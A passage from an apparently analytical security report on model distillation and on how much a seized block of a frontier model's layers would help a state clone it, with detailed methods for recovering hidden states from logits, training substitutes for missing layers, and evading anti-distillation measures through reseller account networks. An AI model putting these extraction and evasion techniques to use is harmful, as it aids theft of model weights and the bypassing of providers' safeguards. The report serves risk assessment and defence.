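Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

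OpenAI and Google made similar complaints in February. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Google's case was smaller, involving more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone its Gemini chatbot, according to an NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026).

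The US government has since backed the US companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names six firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and StepFun. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

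The accused firms have said little. TechInformed noted in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime is one of the seven labs in Anthropic's September report. Reuters reported that Chinese officials made a similar defence in talks with the US Commerce Department in July. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

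Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence, but the records are private. The government advisory may not be independent confirmation, since Anthropic passes its findings to the authorities.

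The published figures and dates also leave questions open. The June letter and the September report cover overlapping periods. If both counts are complete, Alibaba's operators made at least 122 million exchanges between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, over three times the daily average in the letter. That is possible, given the reported peak, but Anthropic may also have attributed older traffic to Alibaba after the letter. The government advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The advisory may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but its time range would still be wrong.

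It is well established that distillation takes place, partly from the Chinese researchers' own papers. The evidence for its scale comes largely from Anthropic's own claims. Its effect on the finished models is the most disputed point. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

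### How providers detect and block distillation

A single distillation prompt usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might do. A campaign becomes recognisable when the same kind of request arrives tens of thousands of times from accounts that behave alike, all aimed at skills that are valuable for training. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts as well as within them, and train classifiers to recognise attempts to draw out reasoning. The three US agencies suggest watching for accounts that use far more than a subscription would normally cover, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. Alibaba's peak works out at up to 850 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A busy software agent might do the same, so high volume alone is weak evidence of distillation.

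Providers that suspect a campaign can ban the accounts, demand stronger proof of identity, warn other companies, or keep answering but make the answers less useful. The agencies recommend subtly changing the responses that suspected distillers receive, and researchers are studying how to do this without harming ordinary customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), for example, proposes a defence that works on the logits. Altered answers could harm the attacker more than a ban, because the attacker may spend a large training budget before noticing. But the agencies report that the Chinese firms test the quality of the answers they collect in order to spot such countermeasures.

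Providers have had only modest success so far in stopping distillation. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, says that the leading companies have had mixed success against misuse in general, and that stricter controls make their products harder to use. Resellers run large networks of accounts and replace those that a provider bans. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts, which mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another group. The 151 million exchanges are also a sign of the difficulty, since Claude had answered a great many requests before Anthropic could stop the campaign. In the MiniMax case, Anthropic did at least notice the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

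If these reports are right, owners who close a host state's official account after a seizure may only lead the state to use a reseller instead. The state would then receive little more than text, and would constantly risk bans and altered answers.

### What queries alone have achieved

Distillation has produced copies of a model's behaviour on particular tasks. For a narrow skill, a few thousand answers may be enough to make the attempt worthwhile, as in the Shanghai project, if the student is already a capable model. The broad campaigns that Anthropic describes used millions of exchanges, in one case more than 150 million, and the firms behind them had strong models, large computing resources and experienced staff. TechInformed placed the models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among the top 15 on a widely used performance ranking in February 2026, but nobody outside these firms can say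 how much of that position they owe to Claude.

Even the largest campaign was small compared with training a model from scratch. The US agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens. According to Brown and colleagues, Alibaba trained its older Qwen2 on 7 trillion, nearly 50 times as many. Long programming sessions could make the campaign's total considerably higher, but Alibaba probably used the collected answers to refine a model it had trained mostly on other data.

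Nobody has publicly shown a functional copy of a frontier model. The closest result is a six-layer student model trained by Gharami and colleagues, which matched its teacher only on the measures they chose. Distillation does not aim for an exact copy, and it works just as well when the student has a different architecture.

A host state without a fragment would therefore probably train the best open model it could get on the deployed model's answers, and get a system that does well in the fields it cared about. Using a fragment would have to give a better result than this to be worthwhile, which is fairly hard. An open model is complete and already works, whereas 20 layers out of 80 cannot produce a sentence until the host state finds a substitute for the other 60.

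## What a fragment adds to each query

Every answer from the deployed model carries some information about the layers that the host state lacks. How much a fragment helps the state extract that information depends on which layers it seized and what the service returns. We assume for now that the seized layers are identical to those in the deployed model, although in practice they would be older.

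### The safety test in SLIP

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) gives a formal test for this comparison. It proposes running most of a language model on a cheap, insecure machine and keeping a small, valuable part on a secure server. The attacker controls the insecure machine, knows the architecture and can query the whole model, which is close to the host state's position. The paper defines a split as safe if this attacker can do no better than someone who can only query the model.

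The test measures a copy by its risk, which is its average loss on the task's data. A copy M₁ is an ε-approximation of the original M₂ if

risk(M₁) ≤ (1 + ε) · risk(M₂)

so a smaller ε means a better copy. Suppose an attacker with the exposed part and queries can build an ε₁-approximation in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. The split is safe if, for every such attacker, another attacker with queries alone can build an ε₂-approximation in polynomial time, with ε₂ close to ε₁. The formula above comes from the follow-up paper by Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025), *SLIP-SEC*. The 2024 version has 1 − ε, which would require the copy to beat the original and is presumably a misprint.

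In an invented example, the deployed model has a risk of 2.0, the best copy made from queries alone reaches 2.2, and the best copy made from queries and the fragment reaches 2.1. Then ε₂ is 0.10 and ε₁ is 0.05. The definition sets no threshold for "close", so it doesn't settle whether this split is safe.

Polynomial time is also a very loose limit. Training a new model on the deployed model's answers would normally fall within it, so a fragment could save nine tenths of that cost and the split would still pass. Both papers mention a more practical standard in a footnote: an attack is efficient if it takes far less computing than retraining the model from scratch. A custody assessment needs something similar, so the fragment's added value is best defined at a fixed budget:

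V = R(queries) − R(queries and fragment)

where each R is the lowest risk that an attacker can reach with the same resources. In the invented case, V is 0.1.

The host state can always ignore the fragment, so the true value of V cannot be negative. Experimenters can still measure a negative value if their method uses the fragment badly, or too high a value if they compare the fragment with a weak queries-only attack.

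Refael and colleagues only hypothesize that every large language model has a safe split. They look for one by keeping the most informative components of selected matrices on the secure server. Engineers who divide a model into layer blocks choose the boundaries for speed, so the hypothesis, even if true, gives no reason to think a layer block is safe to lose.

### The output matrix turns probabilities into hidden states

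The fourth site in the example model holds the output matrix. If the service returns enough probabilities, a host state with this matrix can calculate the final hidden state used to predict each token.

For example, a toy model with three tokens and a hidden size of 2 has an output matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the final hidden state is (2, −1), the logits are 2, −1 and 1, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.705, 0.035 and 0.259. Adding 5 to all three logits would give the same probabilities, so the probabilities reveal the differences between the logits but not their actual values. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities.

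The logarithms here are −0.349, −3.349 and −1.349. Call the hidden state (h₁, h₂). The first logarithm minus the third is 1, and according to the matrix this difference equals h₁ − (h₁ + h₂) = −h₂, so h₂ = −1. The second minus the third is −2, which equals h₂ − (h₁ + h₂) = −h₁, so h₁ = 2. The attacker has recovered the hidden state (2, −1) without knowing the constant.

At full size, each difference gives one linear equation in 8,192 unknowns, so the host state normally needs the probabilities of 8,193 tokens at one position. A service that shows probabilities for only the top 20 tokens gives 19 equations, and one that returns only text gives none. An ordinary customer of a current service can therefore do little with the matrix in this way.

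The output matrix would help more with a service that still let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knows the output space can get all the probabilities for one prompt with about 800 calls instead of 25,000. An outsider needs thousands of complete outputs to find that space, whereas a state with the output matrix has it from the start. In this report's example model, the saving per prompt would only be about fourfold, because the vocabulary is about four times the hidden size.

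If the service returns all logits, the held matrix adds very little. Queries alone then reveal W·G, the output matrix in unknown coordinates, and with it the hidden states in the same coordinates:

Q = W·H = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·H)

In the toy model, an outsider might find the rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the hidden state (−1, 2), which give the same logits as before. The two coordinates are swapped, but no information is lost. A student model can learn to predict these states just as well as it could the original ones. The true coordinates matter only to someone who wants to connect the states to other layers of the original model.

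Outsiders could in theory learn more about G. Because the model rescales its final hidden state to a standard length, its logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), fitting this ellipse to enough outputs gives the singular values, rotation and bias of the final layer, but doing so is practically infeasible with known methods for sufficiently large models. For the example model, the fit would have about 34 million unknown coefficients and require at least as many logit vectors. A host state that seized the fourth site can read the same information from a file.

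### Bottom layers show what goes into the missing part

A host state that seized the first site can run the token table and the first 20 layers on its own machines. This gives it the exact hidden states at the boundary for any text, without querying the deployed model. It needs the deployed model's answer only to see what the other 60 layers do with those hidden states. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 hidden states at the boundary, or 8.2 million numbers, and the host state can calculate them even if the service returns only text.

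The calculated boundary states are exact only if the host state has every token the deployed model has processed. Owners often put hidden instructions before a customer's prompt, and they may also hide the reasoning trace. These tokens affect the hidden states of all later ones, so leaving them out makes the boundary states slightly wrong, or badly wrong if the trace is long. A consortium partner who could see both the instructions and the trace would not have this problem.

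Knowing a model's bottom layers can make the model easier to copy. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a feature-space shortcut in *Gecko*. In their system for classifying images and sounds privately, the user runs a public, pretrained encoder, and the server runs a small secret predictor on the encrypted result. An attacker who knows the encoder has to learn only how to get from its features to the answers, which may be much simpler than learning how to get there from images.

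They tested this by placing the secret predictor on two kinds of features. One version used only the encoder's final features, which contain little information irrelevant to classification. The other combined features from several depths. With 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of the first version were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of the second. The shortcut was therefore largest when the known layers left the least processing for the secret predictor. In the example model, three quarters of the layers lie above the boundary, so the effect would probably be much weaker, though nobody has measured it for a language model divided this way.

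In the extreme case, the attacker has everything except the output matrix W. The attacker can then calculate every final hidden state, so W is the only unknown in Q = W·H. In the example model, about 8,200 prompts with full logits would be enough to solve for W, and the unknown matrix G would not arise. Carlini and colleagues mention work from 2021 in which Zanella-Béguelin and co-authors extracted a private final layer on top of a public encoder.

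Anyone who can see a single matrix's inputs and outputs can recover the matrix by solving linear equations. Refael and colleagues point out that this also works through an invertible activation function, which is why their scheme disguises the values that pass between the two machines. But the host state sees the input to layer 21 and the output of the whole model, with 60 layers in between.

### Why exact recovery is still out of reach

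The best recent result on exact recovery covers only part of one layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) attacks the kind of feed-forward step that many current language models use. Each unit multiplies two quantities calculated from the input, a plain weighted sum and a gate that has first passed through a curved activation function.

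The attack changes the input by tiny amounts and measures how the output curves, which suggests the direction of each gate's weights. It then compares the outputs for an input x and its opposite, −x. Half the difference between them is the same whichever sign the gate has, so the attacker can use it to work out the gate's size and the other weights. The attacker determines the sign from half the sum, which does depend on it.

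Shi and Fu tested the method on six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 64-bit precision. They tried to reproduce 128 of 1,024 outputs, and the typical error was below 0.001 per cent. Some layers took about 28 million queries. A smaller test on one layer used 16-bit precision, which is closer to how providers serve models. The typical error there was 4.6 per cent, and only about 2 per cent of the recovered weights matched the originals exactly.

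A host state with the bottom layers cannot carry out this attack through ordinary queries. It can change the boundary states only by changing the text, and there is generally no text whose boundary state is −x or a tiny step from x. It also can't see the output of the feed-forward step, because attention and dozens more layers process it before the user sees any output. Shi and Fu say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs remains unsolved. The attention results of Bhattamishra and colleagues have the same limits.

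The seized bottom layers therefore help the state train a substitute for the missing 60 layers, but not calculate their weights. Even this help may be only a modest improvement on queries alone, because an attacker without a fragment can use the bottom layers of an open model. In another test by Wei and colleagues, attackers who used the target's exact public encoder did not consistently do better than attackers who used a different one. That encoder was generic, however, whereas the seized layers were trained together with the rest of the deployed model and fit it in a way that an open model's layers do not.

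### Top layers carry errors back to the boundary

A host state that seized the fourth site has layers 61 to 80 and the output matrix. It can build a substitute for the bottom 60 layers, pass the substitute's hidden states through the seized layers, and compare the resulting probabilities with those of the deployed model. Training then works backwards from the difference through the seized layers to find how each number in those hidden states should change.

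The toy model shows the last step of this calculation. Suppose the substitute produces the hidden state (1, 0) instead of the correct (2, −1). Its probabilities are 0.422, 0.155 and 0.422, so the first is too low by 0.283 and the other two are too high by 0.120 and 0.163. Multiplying these errors by the output matrix shows how to correct the hidden state. The first number should rise in proportion to 0.120 and the second should fall in proportion to 0.283, which moves both toward their correct values. Training repeats the process for each layer down to the boundary, using that layer's weights.

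When queries return only text, the correction is much noisier, as in ordinary distillation, so the top layers are more useful to someone who can see the model's output probabilities.

The host state's top layers are already correct, so any remaining error in the answer must come from the substitute layers below. An ordinary student model also carries errors back through its top layers, but those errors may come from anywhere in the network, and training adjusts all the layers at once. Having the original top layers should make training more efficient, but this is an inference from how the method works, and no experiment has tested it on a language model with three quarters of its layers missing.

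The held layers can process hidden states only in the deployed model's coordinates, and an open model's bottom layers use different ones. The state would have to train a converter between the two, or retrain the open model's layers to produce hidden states that the held layers can use.

Another possibility, if the state can see all the logits, is to try to calculate the correct boundary states directly. It can recover each token's final hidden state, except for the vector's length, which the last rescaling step discards. It could then search for the states entering layer 61 that would produce those final states. There are almost as many equations as unknowns, but the equations are nonlinear, and there may be several solutions or none that a computer can find. If the search worked, the state would have 8,192 target numbers per token for training its substitute, which is much more detailed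 than a set of probabilities.

### A middle block gives neither inputs nor errors

Layers 21 to 40 cannot process real text on their own, because the hidden states they need come from the missing layers below. The host state also cannot tell what their output should be, because it cannot see how the missing layers above would use it. The host state needs substitutes for the missing layers on both sides before it can compare anything with the deployed model's answers. At first, those comparisons would reveal little about the boundaries, because either substitute could cause a mismatch.

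The middle block contains some information about its neighbours. Carlini and colleagues proved that outputs alone do not reveal the model's internal coordinates, but even one original layer determines them, because its weights work in only one set of coordinates. Someone who has the block can therefore tell what form its inputs and outputs must take, but not which states belong to which text.

The state might insert the seized layers between the bottom and top layers of an open model, with a trained converter at each boundary. To be useful, the combined model would have to outperform the same open model left intact. Seized middle layers therefore seem likely to add less than layers from the bottom or top, although no experiment has compared the three positions in this setting.

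### Held weights as starting values

Wherever the fragment comes from, it reduces the number of unknown weights in the example model from 70 billion to 52.5 billion, and a quarter of the copy no longer has to start from random values. But a copy that starts from an open model has no random weights anyway, so the fragment's value then depends on whether its 20 original layers are a better start than the layers they would replace.

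The state also has to decide whether to keep the held weights fixed or let training change them. Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that letting them change can work better, even when they are exactly right. The attackers in their experiments knew the target's encoder exactly. With 6,400 queries, those who started from the pretrained weights and trained the whole network reached 85.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.4 per cent for those who froze the main part of the encoder and 55.8 per cent for those who froze all of it. Frozen weights can evidently limit accuracy, even when correct, if the rest of the network cannot adapt to them well enough. Someone who tested only frozen layers might therefore conclude that a fragment has no value, or even a negative one.

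Exposed weights can help a great deal when they come from the target's own private training. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues protected only some of the neurons in the first two layers of an image classifier and exposed everything else. The exposed part could not classify images accurately by itself, but combined with 5,000 queries it raised the accuracy of the attackers' copy by 43 to 44 percentage points. The host state would be in a far weaker position, because it would have only a quarter of a large network, while these attackers had most of a small one.

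### The three positions compared

The three positions leave equally many weights unknown, but the state faces a different task in each case.

| Seized layers | What the state can calculate | What is missing | What it must learn from queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 20, with the token table | The states entering layer 21, for any text it knows in full | Layers 21 to 80 and the output matrix | How 60 layers turn those states into answers |
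| 21 to 40, or 41 to 60 | What the block does to a given state, but not which states real text produces | 60 layers, some below and some above, with the token table and output matrix | How to turn text into suitable states, and how to turn the block's output into answers |
| 61 to 80, with the output matrix | The probabilities that follow from a given state entering layer 61 | The token table and layers 1 to 60 | How to turn text into states that layer 61 can use |

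If the state receives only text, the bottom block is probably more useful than the top block, because it provides exact boundary states whatever the service returns. Tests by Refael and colleagues also support this, since bypassing early layers did the most damage, though a layer the model needs may still be easy to replace with one from an open model. Full logits would favour the top block, because they make the errors at the boundary more precise and may even let the state calculate the correct boundary states.

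Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix as both token table and output matrix. In such a model, the first site would hold the output matrix too. If queries returned enough probabilities per token, the state could calculate the hidden states entering and leaving the missing 60 layers, then train a substitute to turn the first into the second.

The middle block, layers 21 to 40, would be much more valuable to a host state that had copied it secretly and was still helping to serve the model. When the state submitted its own texts, the site running layers 1 to 20 would send it the true hidden states, which it could use to train a substitute for those layers without involving the rest of the model. Running its own block on these states would give it the inputs to layer 41, which it could pair with the deployed model's answers to train a substitute for the top 40 layers. It could therefore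 train the two missing parts separately, with known inputs and target outputs for each.

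## Experiments in which part of a model was exposed and the whole could be queried

The closest published experiments come from research on protected hardware. Companies often want to run a secret model on phones or customers' servers, where anyone who has the machine can read its memory. Many processors include a secure enclave, an isolated area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. However, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a model entirely inside an enclave can be up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore shield a small part of the model in the enclave and leave the rest exposed on an ordinary graphics processor.

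As with SLIP, whoever controls such a machine has part of the model and can query the whole, much like the host state. But the enclave typically holds between 1 and 20 per cent of the model, so these attackers have most of it, whereas the host state in the example has a quarter. The exposed layers also belong to the same version of the model that answers the queries, which would not be true of a fragment seized during training.

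Most designers of these schemes assume that an attacker who can query the model gains little more from the exposed part. If they are right, a seized fragment might also add almost nothing to query access.

### Image classifiers with a few layers shielded

Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption. They reviewed schemes published between 2018 and 2023, sorted ten of them into five types and attacked one of each type. In each attack, they downloaded a public model with the same architecture as the target and replaced its corresponding layers with the target's exposed layers. They then sent images to the target and trained the combined model on its answers. The target returned only a label for each image, without probabilities, and the number of queries was below 1 per cent of the number of training images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so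 the attackers had fewer than 500 labels for this dataset.

The queries-only attackers had the same budget and started from the same public model, but could not use the exposed layers. Comparing their results with those of the attackers who could use the layers comes close to measuring what the fragment adds. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the average over 12 combinations of network and image set.

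| What the enclave held | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 (per cent) | Average accuracy relative to queries only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (all weights exposed) | 95.9 | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 87.6 | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 93.9 | 4.03 |
| The largest 1 per cent of weights | 89.9 | 3.91 |
| A random 20 per cent of layers | 92.6 | 3.76 |
| The ReLU steps, with the exposed weights disguised | 91.6 | 4.28 |
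| Everything (queries only) | 19.9 | 1.00 |

For ResNet18, access to the exposed layers improved the attackers' copies by 68 to 74 percentage points, bringing them within 9 points of the original. Under all five schemes, the attackers did much better than with queries alone.

The averages depend heavily on how badly the queries-only attackers did. On face photographs, where they reached 45 to 49 per cent accuracy, the exposed layers multiplied that by 1.2 to 2. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a copy of another network made with queries alone reached only 11 per cent, and the exposed layers multiplied that by about six. Even the 19.9 per cent for ResNet18 looks low for an attacker who starts from a pretrained network, since guessing gives 10 per cent. A better training method might have raised the baseline and made the exposed layers look less valuable.

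Zhang and colleagues attribute the leak to the order in which owners train and shield a model. The owner trains every layer of a public model on private data and only then decides which layers to shield, so the private data has also changed the layers left exposed. In their alternative, TEESlice, only the shielded weights are trained on private data, and the average ratio fell to 1.23.

Disguising the exposed weights did not help much, because the attackers recovered 95 per cent of them by comparing the disguised weights with the public model. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer scheme for language models. Its attack reconstructs the owner's weights from the disguised ones and the public starting model, without any queries. According to *MirageNet* (2026), attackers who combine recovered weights with queries get clones that are nearly identical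 to the original. A consortium that disguised the weights at each site would therefore need a much stronger method than these, at least if it built its model on a public one.

These experiments are hard to apply to the host state for two reasons. First, the networks were small image classifiers. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, less than 1/6,000 as many as the example model, and it chooses among a few classes instead of writing text. Second, and more importantly, the attackers already had layers similar to the ones they were missing, because the target was a further-trained version of the public model. The public layers that filled the gaps had weights close to the shielded ones and worked in the same coordinates. If a consortium trains its model from scratch, there is no similar public version of the missing 60 layers. A consortium that started from an open model to save money would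 be much closer to the situation that Zhang and colleagues tested.

They also measured how much of the model the owner would have to shield before the exposed part stopped helping attackers. For AlexNet, another image classifier, they moved layers into the enclave one at a time, starting from the output. On two of the four image sets, the attackers did no better than with queries alone once the enclave did 39 per cent of the computation. On the other two, this happened only when the enclave held the entire network. Seizing the bottom quarter of the network would therefore have helped attackers only on the second pair of image sets. Zhang and colleagues found no rule that predicted the threshold and concluded that an owner would have to measure it separately for each model and dataset.

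### Attackers who know where the missing layers came from

Among language models, the attacker's task is easiest when the bottom part, the encoder, is public and only a single layer on top is private. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) studied text classifiers of this kind. If the owner left the public encoder unchanged, the attacker can solve for the private layer with linear equations, as for an unknown output matrix. For an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, a common size, 769 suitable queries that return full numerical scores would determine the whole layer, including its constant term.

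According to *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, this attack needs so few queries, and such ordinary ones, that the owner cannot distinguish it from legitimate use. When the owner had trained the encoder further, the attacker's public version matched it only approximately, so the equations no longer held exactly. Combining the equations with ordinary training still worked better than training alone, with no extra queries. Knowing most of the model can therefore help even when that knowledge is slightly wrong, though in both cases the attacker lacked only one simple layer.

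In a more recent experiment, a larger part of the model is hidden from the attacker. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging to Model Clone* (Wu, Hao and Lim, 2026) examines a form of collaboration in which several parties start from the same pretrained model, train it on different tasks and then merge only their bottom layers, keeping their top layers private. The attacker is one of these parties and wants to copy another's complete model.

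In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the parties shared 75 per cent of their layers by default. The attackers froze the bottom layers they knew and trained a substitute for the private top layers, using about 100 queries to the victim's model. Wu and colleagues varied whether the attackers had the victim's exact bottom layers or only the merged version, whether they knew the structure of the private layers, and whether they had some of the victim's data. Attackers who knew the structure could start the substitute from the public pretrained weights.

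The table gives the results for the smallest of the three image models when the attackers had none of the victim's data.

| What the attackers knew | Copy's accuracy on satellite images (per cent) | Copy's accuracy on textures (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the weights (best queries-only method) | 52.2 | 7.2 |
| The victim's exact bottom layers | 53.7 | 37.3 |
| The structure of the private part, with the merged bottom layers | 48.5 | 2.7 |
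| The exact bottom layers and the private structure | 98.4 | 85.2 |

On satellite images, neither kind of knowledge helped much alone, but the two together nearly doubled the copy's accuracy. This fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the exposed layers were so valuable because the attackers could fill in the missing layers with related public ones. A host state would also know the structure, but it would have no pretrained weights that matched the missing layers.

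The results were inconsistent across models. For the largest model, knowing the exact bottom layers lowered accuracy on satellite images from 93.8 to 52.5 per cent, but raised accuracy on textures from 65.4 to 97.9 per cent. More knowledge should never hurt an attacker who uses it well, so the drop probably reflects the training method. Freezing the bottom layers may have contributed, as it did in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. A single row of results is therefore not a reliable measure of exactly how much a fragment helps an attacker.

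Wu and colleagues also varied how many layers the parties shared, and the copy's accuracy generally rose with that number. On satellite images, the copy did better than the merged model (their lower reference point) for almost every division, but not when the parties shared only the first layer. On textures, it did better only once they shared seven layers. The host state's fragment is a quarter of the model, which here would be three layers. That would have been enough to beat the merged model on satellite images but not on textures.

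### Llama 2 with layers shielded at the top or the bottom

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, ran the largest experiments of this kind on language models. They considered a developer who installs a model in a hospital's own data centre, exposes most layers so the hospital can adapt them, and shields a few in an enclave. Their largest model, Llama2-70B, has 80 layers, like the example model.

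The attackers knew the architecture and had the exposed layers. They replaced the shielded layers with new ones that had random weights, then trained the result on the complete model's answers. The main set of queries contained 51,000 examples, half from a collection of general instructions called Alpaca and half from the training questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The researchers tested each copy on 16 benchmarks and calculated

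R = score of the copy / score of the original

for each one, then averaged the results. A copy with an average R of 100 per cent would be a task-level copy, though not necessarily a functional one.

| Shielded layers | Average R, Llama2-70B (per cent) | Average R, Llama2-7B (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The last layer | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| The first two layers (70B) or the first layer (7B) | 21.9 | 25.3 |
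| All except the first six | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| All | 22.8 | 25.9 |

Shielding the last layer gave little protection. The copy of Llama2-70B kept 96.7 per cent of the original's score on MMLU and 79.6 per cent on school mathematics problems, but only 58.6 per cent on programming. The copy of the 7B model scored 10 per cent higher than its original on MMLU. It probably learned something from the MMLU training questions, so these percentages measure both success in copying and the benefit of the training data.

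With the first two layers shielded, the attackers had 97.5 per cent of the weights, but their copy was no better than one made without any of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that shielding a few bottom layers can protect a model nearly as well as shielding all of it. They also increased the query set for Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000 examples. The copy made without the original's last layer improved from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent, while the copy made without its first layer rose only from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent.

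The third row of the table is the closest published result to a seizure of the first site. The attackers had only the first six layers, which are 7.5 per cent of the larger model's layers and 19 per cent of the smaller one's. The second figure is not far below the host state's quarter. The fragment produced no measurable gain over having no weights in either model. The comparison puts the fragment at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers also added random noise to the model's output scores in this test, as a further defence, but did not do so when they shielded the whole model.

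### The fully shielded baseline was close to guessing

The conclusion that shielding two layers protects the model as well as shielding all eighty depends on how well the fully shielded baseline performed. Five of the 16 benchmarks test common sense with multiple-choice questions. Two of them offer two options and three usually offer four, so guessing gets 35 per cent on average. Llama2-70B scored about 74 per cent on these five benchmarks. The copy made with every layer shielded scored 47.8 per cent of that, or about 35 per cent, which is no better than guessing. It scored almost zero on school mathematics, programming and factual questions without options.

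The baseline copy had therefore learned almost nothing. Its 70 billion weights started out random, and the attackers trained them on only 51,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each. That is at most 26 million tokens, whereas Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion. A real attacker with only query access would start from an open model. Someone who wanted a substitute for Llama2-7B could have downloaded Mistral-7B, another model in the same experiments, and had a system of comparable ability before sending any queries.

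The average R of 22 or 23 per cent is thus the lowest value that these benchmarks can show, so this experiment cannot reveal differences in how easily the copies at that value could be repaired. A copy that lacks two layers might need only a hundredth of the further training needed by one that lacks eighty. The result supports the narrower claim that an attacker with about 50,000 queries, random replacement layers and a short training run cannot repair a model whose first layers are missing.

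The larger query sets extend this claim only a little, because even 500,000 examples contain at most 256 million tokens, nearly 600 times fewer than the estimated 150 billion tokens in the largest campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Still, ten times as much data made almost no difference when a single layer was missing. If queries had been the main limit, the score should have started to rise.

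The training method may have limited the results more than the data did. Huang and colleagues used the settings Meta had used to refine a finished model, in which each training step changes the weights very little. Such small steps suit a network that is already nearly right, but they can leave a random layer close to where it started. The researchers also tried training the replacement layers directly on the hidden states that the shielded layers produced, which is similar to what the operator of a serving site would see. If they recorded a hidden state for every token, they had up to 214 billion numbers for learning 1.7 billion missing weights. The copy of Llama2-70B still reached only 22.4 per cent. A shortage of information seems unlikely to explain this result, and a state with experienced staff would certainly try other methods.

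The host state would also try better starting weights. When Zhang and colleagues shielded the first four layers of their image classifiers, the copies were almost as good as the originals. When Huang and colleagues shielded the first layers of Llama 2, the copies were useless. Images and text may differ, but the attackers also replaced the shielded layers differently. In Zhang's study they used layers from a related public model, and in Huang's they used random weights. The host state would be somewhere in between, since it could connect layers from an open language model through a trained converter, which neither team tested.

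### Where in the model the protection ends

Huang and colleagues also shielded one layer at a time in different positions. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the copy stayed near 20 per cent when the missing layer was among roughly the first 14, and improved when it was higher up. They call this point of change the transition layer. In Mistral-7B, which also has 32 layers, the transition came at layer 24. In two smaller models, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, only the first pair of layers gave good protection. In OPT-350M, the smallest model, the best layers to shield were in the middle. The transition's position varies too much across these models to predict where it would fall in a frontier model.

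They offer a theorem to explain why such a transition exists. It describes a simplified transformer in which each layer computes

X′ = X + A·X

where X is a matrix with one row per token and A contains the attention weights. Each row of A sums to 1, so A·X replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. In the proof, whatever the tokens have in common doubles at every layer, while the differences between them grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. As the number of layers increases, the common part can therefore drown out the differences.

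Suppose the model has L layers and the attacker has replaced the one at position αL, so that α is 0 at the bottom and 1 at the top. The proof shows that after the last layer, the differences are at most proportional to

((1 + β) / 2^(1−α))^L

relative to the common part. This shrinks to zero as L grows if α is smaller than

α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, for example, α* is 0.415, which would put the transition at about layer 33 of 80. If the replaced layer is below this point and its weights come from a continuous random distribution, every token almost certainly ends up with the same vector. If it is above this point, the theorem shows only that differences between tokens survive for some models and inputs.

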